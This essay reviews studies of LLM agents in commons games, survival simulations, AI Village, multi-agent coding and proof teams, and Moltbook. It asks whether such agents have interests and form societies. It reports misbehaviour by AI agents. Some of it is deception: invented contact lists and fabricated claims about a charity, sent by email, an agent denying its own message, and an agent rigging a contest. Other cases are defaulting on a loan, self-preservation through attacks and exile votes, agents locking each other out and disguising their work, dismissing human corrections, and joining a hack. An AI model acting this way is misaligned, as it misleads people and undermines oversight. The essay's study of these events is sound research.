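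The first premise is close to a definition. A fisher who takes a small catch is cooperating only if a larger one would have benefited them more. The cloned robots in Floreano and colleagues' experiment guided each other to food, but their interests never clashed, so Downes and colleagues would call that coordination. They also say that bargaining, collective action, forming new norms and designing institutions require interests. Conventions, changes of opinion and the spread of an existing norm don't.

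They support the second premise by comparing two kinds of text. In the record of a chess game, the moves determine who won, so a model that learns to predict the moves can also learn which ones are good. A story about a man who betrays his business partner describes what he did and what happened next, but not what he would have earned by staying loyal, so a reader can't work out how strong the temptation was. The consequences for the man also have no effect on the model that predicts his story.

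Downes and colleagues direct this argument at the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", a popular idea in AI that general methods with enough computing power beat methods that rely on knowledge experts write in by hand. They reply that in Sutton's examples, both methods attempted the same task, such as winning at chess. Social scientists who replace hand-built agents with language models also change the task, from acting in a situation to predicting text about it.

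Downes and colleagues cite work finding that Llama 3 8B was already unusually willing to cooperate before the training that makes chatbots helpful, and became less so afterwards. This is consistent with agents learning the tendency from ordinary text, although many researchers attribute it to the later training. The work covers only one model and one game.

The weak point of the second premise is what counts as an interest. Downes and colleagues say the agents in Schelling's segregation model had interests, but those agents only followed a rule Schelling had written and never learned from consequences. If a preference that a programmer writes into code counts as an interest, it is hard to see why an instruction to "maximise your own energy" doesn't count too.

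Perhaps the best reply is that Schelling's agents always acted on their rule, whereas a language model may follow an instruction in one scene and ignore it in another. That would make the dispute partly empirical, because researchers can measure how consistently an agent pursues its own advantage.

Another difficulty is that some human volunteers in economics experiments *free-ride*, benefiting from other people's contributions without making any, when only a few dollars are at stake. So large stakes are evidently unnecessary. Downes and colleagues answer that people bring a lifetime of competition and concern for their reputation into the laboratory, which a prompt can't supply.

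### A poor environment or a disinterested agent

Li and Tao blame the environment for the failures of social simulation, while Downes and colleagues blame the agent. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need a world in which one agent's choices affect the others. They could put ordinary language models in it, with and without lasting consequences, along with models trained on the consequences of their own choices. They would look mainly at the mix of types in the group, such as free riders, agents that cooperate only if others do, and agents that punish, and less at the total harvest.

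If ordinary models produced a human-like mix, Li and Tao's explanation would be more plausible. Downes and colleagues would have a strong case if only the models trained on consequences produced one. They have proposed this experiment but not run it.

### The pilot with 540 agents

Downes and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Agents in groups of four shared a store of 200 units of materials, which partly refilled after each of eight periods. In each period, an agent could request up to 36 units. There were three versions, each with 60 agents per model:

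- **Version A** had stated payoffs. Agents learned that the materials supplied their region for that period, and nothing carried over.
- **Version B** had lasting consequences. Each agent had a reserve of 50 units. Its requests went into the reserve, each period cost it 20 units, and it was out for good if the reserve reached zero.
- **Version C** told the same story but left out what happened to the materials.

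An agent in version B that requests r units every time survives all eight periods if

50 + 8r − 8 × 20 > 0, so r > 13.75.

An agent that always requests 13 units loses 7 per period, so it has 1 unit left after seven periods and is out in the eighth. Timing matters as well as the average. An agent that requests 5 units in each of the first four periods is out by the end of the fourth, even if it planned to request 36 in each later period and average 20.5.

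In version A, Claude agents requested 17.7 more units in the last period than they had on average in the middle of the game, and Llama agents requested 9.2 more. By then there was no future to save the materials for. In version B, the increases were only 6.0 for Claude and 0.6 for Llama. Downes and colleagues conclude that lasting consequences restrained the agents. But a larger final request could only have helped an agent in version B survive, so it isn't clear why having something to lose would make it ask for less.

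In version B, 22% of Claude agents, 25% of Llama agents and 32% of Nova agents ran out of reserves. Nova agents raised their requests over time but started too low, and most that failed did so between the fifth and seventh periods.

After the game, each surviving agent stated how much it would request at ten levels of requests by the others. If the others requested little, Llama agents in version A would request 30 units or more, while those in version B would request about 18, slightly more than they needed to survive. Nova's answers differed between the versions in a similar way, but Claude's did not. None of the 493 agents that answered was a free rider, defined here as an agent that would request the maximum whatever the others did. In the human experiment that Downes and colleagues use for comparison, about 30% of people were free riders, although the game was different.

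### What remains without a dilemma

Downes and colleagues admit that their world contained no real dilemma. Agents always received what they requested, even from an empty store, and the amount in the store never affected anyone's reserve. A total collapse was supposed to remove all the agents, but it could never happen because an empty store always refilled to 30 units.

A free rider benefits from others' restraint, but in this world no agent's restraint benefited any other agent. We would therefore expect no free riders whether or not the agents had interests. The experiment also can't distinguish between the views of Downes and colleagues and those of Li and Tao, since both would predict failure in a world this poorly connected.

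In version B, 47 of the 180 agents became insolvent because they requested too little, even though requesting 36 units every time would have been safe and harmed nobody. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents acted out the prompt's story about sharing a limited store and ignored the rules that actually applied.

That may be right, but the agents had only the story to go on. An agent that wanted to survive might also have held back if it believed the store needed protecting, but it didn't have to hold back so far. Downes and colleagues ran scripted agents that each took 13.75 units, and the store still had 75 units at the end. The unscripted agents could also see their reserves shrinking. Bad planning would explain the insolvencies about as well as indifference would.

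Version B gave agents both a reserve to track and a penalty for losing it, but there was no comparison with agents that had the same reserve and no penalty. If those agents also lowered their requests to about 18 units, they would be responding to a number in the prompt, not to the threat of removal. The agents also weren't given varied personalities, so they may have behaved alike because the underlying models have a narrow range of behaviour.

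### Free riders in a real dilemma

Language models free-ride in some games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally.

With all seven agents in one group, a token in the pot returns 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that contributed it. Each agent therefore earns more by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. The prompts described these payoffs but did not give the agents a goal.

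Two early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often contributed five tokens or fewer, whereas the four ordinary chat models never did. o1-mini did so 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, although o1-preview played only one game. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

Downes and colleagues reply that better reasoning makes a model act on the payoffs in its prompt but doesn't give it payoffs of its own. They predict that reasoning models will cooperate more when the stated payoffs reward cooperation, which other researchers can test. But with this reply they concede that free riding can appear among agents without interests. Their conclusion then holds only if "defection" means more than the behaviour itself, and researchers can no longer use it to predict how a group will behave.

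The game also let agents enforce a norm of contributing. In each round, they could join a group in which spending one token either gave another member one token or took away three. Most of the chat models joined this group almost every time. The agents did spend tokens to enforce the norm, but all the models preferred rewards to punishments. Their ratio of punishments to rewards was between 0 and 0.88, compared with 1.66 in the human experiment on which the game was based.

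### The shared lake

The 540-agent pilot borrowed its setting from GovSim, an older simulation that did contain a dilemma. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and then discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses. The agents can fish forever if each takes 10 tons a month, but if each takes 20, nothing is left after one month.

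Most of the 15 models, all now old, exhausted the lake, pasture or river within the first two months. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs.

The cause was probably poor foresight rather than greed. When the researchers asked models individually how much to take, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Telling agents how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink made the resource last four months longer on average. An agent that wanted fish for itself would also have had reason to avoid ruining the lake, so the collapses are little evidence of whether the agents had interests. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), GovSim also tells each agent to maximise its long-run harvest, so that goal comes from the agents' instructions.

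Foresight may explain less for newer models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven of them in a similar world where some agents had more power than others. Several did some of the calculations involved almost perfectly but still used up the resource sooner than other models.

Piatti and colleagues also added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. GPT-4o groups then lasted the full year in 33.3% of runs. In one successful run, the newcomer started with a very large catch and reduced it after the others objected. The researchers had written the other agents' instructions to favour neither greed nor cooperation, so the objections are modest evidence of norm enforcement, although the agents could do no more than talk.

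### Voting on who has to leave

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) added starvation and lawmaking to the same fishery. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and is permanently removed if its catch and savings fall short. Agents can propose laws as short computer programs, which take effect if a majority votes for them. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move money between agents or exile an agent.

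In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56 units, so the agents can take 28 a round without shrinking the stock. Five agents need 35 a round, while four need exactly 28. Unless the community has savings, an agent will eventually starve if none leaves.

Agents often wrote exile laws but rarely passed them. Many of these laws gave a general rule without naming anyone, and a test run before the vote showed who the rule would remove. In seven of the eight models, agents were more likely to support a law they had written if it would remove another agent than if it would remove them. Agents running Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own law 85% of the time when it would remove another agent and 3% of the time when it would remove them.

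That is hard to reconcile with complete disinterest. But Rehm also had agents vote repeatedly on the same exile law, changing only a short note in the prompt. Depending on the note, agents approved their own removal between 2.5% and 91% of the time. Notes about duty to the community raised approval, while a note that the removed agent would not survive lowered it. The wording mattered most when the threat was greatest. When fish were plentiful, approval rates under the five notes that Rehm compared most closely differed by no more than nine percentage points.

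In another set of votes, agents passed an exile law 8% of the time when the test run showed who would be exiled, and 55% of the time when the exile would happen only in a later crisis. A gap remained even when agents were shown the full program.

Wording also affects people's choices, so sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that an agent has no interests. But a swing from almost never to almost always is much harder to explain as the same effect. These agents seem to have had only a weak tendency to protect themselves, which one sentence could override.

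Rehm's fishery also gives Li and Tao some support. Its agents really depended on each other, unlike those in the pilot, and they protected themselves at each other's expense. Most of the conflict disappeared when Rehm changed the environment by giving the community 100 units of savings. The same models almost stopped proposing exile, and the share of runs that reached the end without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%.

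### Attacks in a world without food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) presents evidence for a survival interest. In its simulation, which resembles Sugarscape, agents on a grid gather energy and die without it. Moving uses two units of energy and staying put uses one. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions include these rules but don't include a goal of staying alive.

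In the harshest trials, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of them.

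Masumori and Ikegami then added a sentence telling agents they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The researchers interpret GPT-4o's change as a sign of a genuine instinct, since an agent that believes it is only playing has less reason to kill.

A simpler explanation is that the sentence changed the kind of story the model was continuing. The original prompt put two starving strangers together and mentioned that one could "attack and kill" the other. Human writing contains many such scenes, and they often end badly. One attacker told its victim there were "no hard feelings", which sounds like a line from a film. Replacing "kill" with milder words made little difference, but the scene remained the same. The consequences also remained the same when the scene was presented as a game, because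 an agent without energy still died.

Masumori and Ikegami think the behaviour comes from survival reasoning in human text. The agents could still have an interest, since people also acquire some of their preferences from others. A preference with this origin does have to be stable before it counts as the agent's own, and GPT-4o's was not. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more stable, but a handful of trials is weak evidence.

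In another experiment, agents had 20 steps to collect a treasure to the north. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied every time. When it led through poison that would kill them "soon", their compliance fell to 33%. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 50% to 33%. But GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still went for the treasure in every trial.

Refusing to cross may reflect self-preservation, but an agent pursuing only the task could also have refused, because a dead agent can't collect treasure and the instructions left it unclear whether the agent would live long enough to reach it. The three models that always crossed either had no strong tendency to preserve themselves or gave the instruction more weight, which makes a general survival instinct in language models unlikely.

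### Energy that pays for thinking

*The Energy Society* connects survival to something that language models really use up. Five small models spend energy on every token they generate, including the ones they use to reason, and larger models pay more. The cost of a response is

C = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens and S is the size of the model in billions of weights. A response of 4,000 tokens costs a model of size 4 about 120 units and a model of size 9 about 180. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions correctly. An agent that runs out becomes inactive until another agent donates energy to it.

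The prompts told agents that survival was their main motivation, so that concern came from the designers. One sentence also gave each agent a goal, either to maximise its own energy or to maximise the group's total energy. With the selfish goal, no agent in the main experiment donated. With the group goal, donations made up 29% of one agent's actions and between 3% and 13% of three others'. The most generous agent ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which had never happened to it under the selfish goal.

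Agents with a firm interest in their own survival would not give it up this easily. But the donors didn't serve the group's goal very well either. Most donations went to the two largest models, which earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units for every unit they spent. Reviving them used up the group's energy. The donors may have hoped the larger models would start earning more, or they may have been following a familiar story in which a group rescues its fallen members.

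Scarcity didn't produce much hostility. When the researchers halved the number of available questions, the three smallest models still survived every competitive run. In a version that let agents sabotage a question for ten units of energy, they did so only four times. But sabotage used up a turn, so a self-interested agent would usually have done better to answer a question.

### Training on consequences

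The models in all these experiments had fixed weights. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on their own scores in two-player games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player scores higher by betraying the other, but both score higher if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers called the two moves A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.

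In that game, the models started out fairly cooperative. After ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent learned to raise its own score, models from every family tested became greedy in all three games. In a game about dividing coins, agents honestly told each other who valued the coins more, and then each tried to take them all.

The cooperation that came from text disappeared once the models learned from their own results. This supports part of Downes and colleagues' argument, including their prediction that such cooperation would be fragile. Piche and colleagues trained an agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model with fixed weights. In the coin game, the coins are worth more to the player with the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors. The trained agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and took a smaller share.

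But ordinary training made the agents uniformly greedy, which is no closer to the human mix of types than uniform cooperation. Piche and colleagues got different behaviour with a training method called Advantage Alignment, in which an agent learns to favour moves that help its partner when it has been doing well and moves that hurt its partner when it has been doing badly. Six of eight training runs produced agents that generally cooperated with cooperative partners and stopped cooperating with greedy ones. The designers had built this reciprocity into the training, so the consequences the agents faced only partly explain it.

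The punishment still worked. When the researchers trained a new agent to maximise its own score against one of these reciprocal agents, the new agent learned to cooperate because greedy play no longer improved its score. The sanction had its intended effect even though the agents could lose only points.

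## Whether tools and deployment remove the limit

In all these games, the agents' gains and losses stayed inside the simulation. An agent with an email account and an online shop can annoy a stranger or earn real money. Some people therefore argue that the objection to sandboxes was fair for agents in simulated towns but barely applies to agents that work on the open internet.

### Two directions of influence

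The idea of permeability comes from work on trade between AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents deal with each other. Permeability covers influence both into and out of an environment, which can be open in one direction and closed in the other.

| Environment | Can the outside affect it? | Can it affect the outside? |
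|---|---|---|
| A closed town such as Smallville | No | No |
| A simulated town that receives live news | Yes | No |
| Agents with email and money | Yes | Yes |

Live news, like the live data in the simulation Emergence World, gives agents a world that changes in ways no designer planned, which is part of what Chen and colleagues asked for. But agents that can only read the news cannot test their beliefs about the outside world, because nothing they do reaches it, whereas an agent with email can write to someone and ask.

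Tomašev and colleagues also classify agent economies by origin. An *intentional* economy is built deliberately, for example to test agents safely, while a *spontaneous* one forms as people adopt agents for their own reasons. Either kind can be open or closed. A draft plan in Delaware is both intentional and open. It would let AI agents run companies that own assets, under a 30-month trial (Linford, 2026, *Delaware reimagines the company for an age of AI agents*).

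Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, spontaneous and highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately change course. A fully permeable one would amount to agents joining the human economy, while a fully sealed one would be useless because nobody outside could benefit from it. They suggest partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, to make a crash among fast-trading agents less likely to spread. The researchers who built Smallville could decide how permeable it was, but no single actor controls the permeability of a whole economy because it depends on many people's choices.

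### The case that the limit is gone

The reply to the sandbox argument has three premises:

1. Sandboxes limited social behaviour by limiting what agents could perceive and change.
2. Tools let agents perceive and change the world outside.
3. Deployment makes agents persistent and gives their actions real consequences.
4. So deployed agents no longer face the limit.

A thought experiment by Ma and Narayanan makes the second premise plausible. They imagine a language model that runs on a server, keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools and moves around the internet. A human gives it a goal, such as making a set amount of money by a set date. The agent looks for work it could sell, such as code fixes or data processing, and for small programs it could charge people to use. It finds websites to offer these on, compares the returns and does more of whatever pays best. The human carries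 out the agent's instructions but contributes no ideas.

This story seems possible, and the agent needs no body. But the human does more than the phrase "autonomous agent" suggests. Besides choosing the goal, the human transfers the money, completes identity checks and gets the agent past the software that websites use to keep bots out. Ma and Narayanan also assume that computing power and energy cost practically nothing, so the agent can't go bankrupt, unlike the agents in *The Energy Society*, which paid for every word they generated. If the agent misses its target, it is no worse off, but the human has less money.

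Ma and Narayanan wanted to show that an agent can be intelligent without a body. These details don't matter for that purpose, but they matter more for a society. The agent has access to the world, but it works alone and has nothing of its own at risk.

The first premise is also open to dispute. Downes and colleagues place the fault in the model, which they think has no interest in what happens to it. If they are right, giving the model a web browser would let it do more but would not correct the fault.

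### AI Village

AI Village is the closest real counterpart to the imagined agent, with the important difference that it has many agents. It opened on 1 April 2025 with four agents and ran for two hours each weekday. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that by late August 2026 it had 27 agents, each a different model, and that a side Village open to humans had another 11.

Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, an email account and a GitHub account for storing code, and shares a group chat with the others. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the agents run on the usual loop and receive a new screenshot after each action, such as a click. Every 40 actions, the program prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember and start again with only its notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them.

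The agents have achieved things outside their own environment. With human viewers helping in the chat, they raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Later, with the chat closed to viewers, they competed to sell merchandise. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, against about $40 for its competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place.

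That is a modest version of Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent, and newer models would probably do much better. This result is enough to show that tools let agents affect the outside world. The third premise, about persistence and consequences, is harder to defend.

### Who bears the loss

An agent can have access to money without having anything to lose. A post in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* is about an agent that got a loan of 5,000 units of a website's pretend currency from someone it didn't know. The agent staked the whole sum on tennis and then wouldn't return it. The borrower was apparently Claude Opus 4.6, since *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by the blogger floomf2653, says that model decided not to repay a loan it had received on a prediction market website.

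The lender and the website were both outside the Village, so this environment was highly permeable. The lender still bore the loss. A person who behaved like this might find it hard to borrow again. So might the agent, but that would deter it only if it remembered the loan and cared about getting another.

The Village's one serious sanction is that staff can remove an agent. They removed OpenAI's o3 after it had spread false information for months, so the prospect of removal, if o3 ever considered it, did not restrain it. Removal is also milder than it sounds, because a retired agent can return later with its memory intact.

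Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly describes agents in markets as having "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Reputation and courts depend on other people keeping records and acting on them, so part of what the agents lack is in their surroundings, and someone could provide it. Agents might still not care about their reputation once they had one.

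Agents with nothing at stake themselves can still act for people who do, as a lawyer does in a dispute over a client's house. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments in which simulated users gave agents everyday tasks that involved sharing something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. When agents had to share a budget, appointing a team leader and stating priorities clearly improved the results.

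Agents of this kind already meet outside the laboratory. For instance, several people's agents can add food to the same DoorDash order. But the experiment used simulated users and had no real consequences, so the trouble came from divided loyalties, which a designer can create just as easily in a sandbox.

### Who sets the goals

Humans usually decide what deployed agents work on. Village staff set a new goal every week or so, repeat it in every prompt and send up to four more steering messages during the week. In business, Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes humans "setting the strategy, and Claude executing the work".

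Assigned goals don't by themselves rule out a society. Most employees also work towards goals that someone else chose, and offices still develop habits, alliances and feuds that no manager ordered. But an observer has to separate the assigned goal from whatever developed around it. If the staff tell the agents to organise an event together, their cooperation on the event is seeded.

The Village's agents often strayed from their instructions. GPT-5 and o3 were notorious for neglecting the assigned goal and working on spreadsheets for weeks. The staff occasionally let the agents choose what to do, and their choices ranged from philosophical conversations with humans to a program that fetches NASA's picture of the day. So the agents' behaviour didn't come entirely from the staff. But the tendency to work on spreadsheets is a trait of particular models, and an agent could show it alone.

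### Records that nobody reads

The Village's agents keep their notes indefinitely, even when the goal changes, which makes them some of the longest-running agents. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, found the notes a poor substitute for memory (*What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*).

When an agent shortens its notes, it tends to keep its conclusions and drop its doubts. "I checked the document thoroughly" may stay in the notes for several rewrites after the agent has lost any record of what it checked. In the next session, the agent treats that sentence as fact. Binksmith mentions a simpler failure, in which an agent leaves its Twitter account out of its notes and never tweets again.

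The agents have responded to the problem by writing onboarding guides, handoff notes, lists of lessons learned and histories of the Village. But they fail to tell newcomers about the guides, and they learn the same lessons again. Agents can also query a search tool, which uses another model to read the chat from the relevant dates and answer. Kozobarich found that even this searchable history did not become part of how the group worked.

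The inert version of *TerraLingua* produced a similar loss of tradition by making texts unreadable. Agents in the Village could read the texts but mostly didn't. Permanent, searchable records therefore aren't enough to give a group a shared past. Some members have to use the records, and they probably need a reason to.

An agent may not trust the record even when it consults it. In one Village game, each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and any that rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the group's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 presented the time-stamped messages, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

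### A missing document and a charity that said no

Access to the open internet did not always correct such mistakes, though critics who think agents lack contact with reality might expect it to. During preparations for the event in the park, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The other agents agreed that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it.

Kozobarich describes what may be the same episode. The agents spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When humans told them so, they took the correction for gaslighting. Their logs recorded the search and their discussion of whether the document was real, and they treated these records as evidence that it existed. In a later history of the Village, Claude Opus 4.5 called the incident "formative", a moment when agents chose their collective experience over the word of those in authority.

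In another project, the agents were supposed to reduce global poverty. They built a website that helps people check which benefits they can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic, rejection. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their website was useful and noted it for use in future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%.

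In this case the agents did get a reply from the outside world, and it was negative. It reached them as text, and they interpreted it to fit the story they were already telling. They then repeated the exaggeration by email. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails during this project and a later one about a game. Most contained invented claims, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the other addresses didn't exist.

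Tekofsky's team searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning for deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did. The Heifer claim could arise without such an intention, because each agent only had to trust the notes and embellish them slightly.

People also ignore bad news and act on weak evidence. But a charity worker who made this claim would risk embarrassment if Heifer called. Because the environment was permeable, the correction reached the agents, but they had no strong reason to act on it.

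### The internet as a designed environment

It is tempting to contrast a sandbox, which somebody designed, with the internet, which is simply there. But an agent on the internet spends its time on websites, and each website has an owner who decides what visitors can see and do. Many owners have decided that visitors should be human. When the Village's agents ran an experiment on human volunteers, AI Digest's summary says that they struggled with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and with platform errors. They collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed. (They had also forgotten to include the conditions they meant to compare.)

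The Village's staff impose further rules. They put the agents in two chat rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest, which affects who talks to whom. At first any viewer could write in the chat, but the staff closed it to them during 2025 to see what the agents would do unaided. After the invented claims and some unwelcome thank-you emails, the staff also required agents to get approval before contacting strangers. The Village has therefore restricted contact with outsiders in both directions as its agents have become more capable.

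The internet still differs from a sandbox, because no single designer knows all its rules and the people and companies on it have purposes of their own. A designer could have written a charity into a simulated town, but would also have had to decide how it replied.

The staff once gave the agents a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks and encouraged them to consider how to use it. If only the lack of a body held agents back, this should have helped. Claude Opus 4 proposed a work of art visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 suggested a scavenger hunt instead. Within five minutes, the agents had praised each other's ideas and expanded them into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors, a data dashboard and an activation that would follow the sun across 24 time zones. The plan became too elaborate to carry out, and the agents wrote documentation although they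 could have asked humans to act.

### What is social in the Village

Several of these episodes are social in the sense that the agents shared a pattern. For example, nobody seeded the contact list. o3 invented it, and the other agents had no reason to believe in it apart from their conversations with o3. The agents were different models, so their agreement can't be explained by their being copies of each other.

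In the saboteur game, the agents could vote a suspect out. They expelled GPT-5 after DeepSeek mistakenly reported a secret egg message in badly indented code. They also voted out an agent called Claude Code that had suffered a technical failure. The next day a staff member explained that the failure was genuine, but the agents decided to let the vote stand. The game supplied the offence and the penalty, so the sanction was seeded, but the agents themselves chose not to reverse it.

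In one case, the Village team tested whether a pattern depended on interaction. During a video game contest, agents announced which games were going well, others switched to those games, and those that switched scored higher than they would have alone. When the team repeated the contest without letting agents share information, they stuck with whatever game they had tried first.

Most of the Village's history has no such comparison. Tekofsky calls its events "existence proofs", which show that something can happen but not how often or why. The Village has one copy of each model, with one set of memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded so many faults in its notes that it came to expect them, and it blamed its own misclicks on the system. Its complaints made other agents doubt their computers. This might be socialisation, but testing that would require fresh copies of the same models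 and a record of how long the doubts lasted.

It is also unclear how much the group adds. In a few trials, Tekofsky's team gave a single agent one of the Village's goals, and it typically did about as well as the whole Village. This is better evidence about usefulness than about social behaviour, since a group can be very social and still achieve less than one of its members would alone. But it is a reason not to credit the group with everything that happened in it.

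The most important missing comparison is a closed Village with the same models, tools and goals but a simulated internet. Without one, the project can't show that access to the real internet changed the agents' social behaviour, because the number of agents, the models, the hours and the rules all changed over the same months. Much of what happened, including agents believing in a list that didn't exist, could have happened in a sandbox.

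### Teams that prove theorems and write software

Some of the most productive agent teams on record in 2026 had no internet access. In September, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days. According to Anthropic's notes on the run, the agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements and proved them, while humans occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

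Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents recovered when Anthropic moved them to a platform with a shared map of the proof. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on.

Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, then removed that platform and raised the number of agents to 1,000. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no internet access. The agents received 60 statements to prove, 47 results from the earlier proof and a shared database. The prompt assigned one agent to lead and divide up the work, and the other 999 to help it. The researchers gave no further guidance on how to organise. The agents used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and they completed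 the proof in 28.7 hours.

The basic hierarchy was seeded, so the agents did not invent management. The case is more interesting as a contrast with the Village, where agents could ignore their archive and carry on. Here, a helper that ignored the list of claimed tasks risked repeating someone else's work. An invented contact list could survive for days in the Village, but a proof that relies on an invented result fails as soon as the computer checks it. These agents had far less access to the outside world than the Village's, but the feedback they got reliably showed when they were wrong.

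The comparison is imperfect because the proof team used newer models and mathematics is unusually easy to check, but it still counts against the idea that agent groups mainly need openness. Software can also be checked, though less strictly. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents worked in a shared codebase without active human intervention, and their compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel.

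A division of labour can also appear without assigned roles. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and the task of finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately and used about a quarter as much computation. But the separate agents had instructions to focus on each project's core directories, and roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside those directories. Within the core directories, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same computation, so specialising had no clear benefit there.

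When agents depend on each other's work, assigned roles may matter less than one would think. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build an online fantasy game. It told some groups only to form teams, gave others a list of teams to form, and gave others a chief executive. All the games were bad, and the instructions made little difference. The choice of model mattered more. Agents running on older models often abandoned changes that clashed with another agent's. Those running on two newer models avoided clashes by rarely editing each other's files, and only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

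Teams like these are harder to interpret than the Village in one respect, because their members are usually copies of one model. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the code the same name. The agents had all started at once and probably made the same choice because they were the same model in the same situation, even though the result looks like a convention.

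Agents may also organise without being asked. According to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many supposedly isolated OpenAI agents organised among themselves in July 2026 and took part in a hack of another company.

Agents can also come into conflict with little cause. Anthropic had noticed agents getting in each other's way in real deployments and designed a test to study this. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at the start. With all the models tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised their own work.

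The agents had nothing of their own to lose, and the researchers gave them their incompatible goals, but no one instructed them how to end the conflict. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, a much more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other agents abandoned their users' tasks and let it have the program.

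## What agents did on Moltbook, an open network

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It has had more than a hundred thousand agents and no experimenter, whereas AI Village has a few dozen agents and a staff who set their goals. On Moltbook, which resembles Reddit, agents write posts in communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, while humans may only watch. Within days of its opening, agents seemed to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and begun developing a secret language.

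Moltbook is a good test of the view that agents need only openness and scale to form a society. Its agents belong to many owners, who choose the agents' models and personalities. The agents run on their owners' computers, often with tools, and the platform is highly permeable. If sandboxes failed to produce societies only because they were small and closed, a society should have had a good chance of forming on Moltbook.

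### An instruction file on a timer

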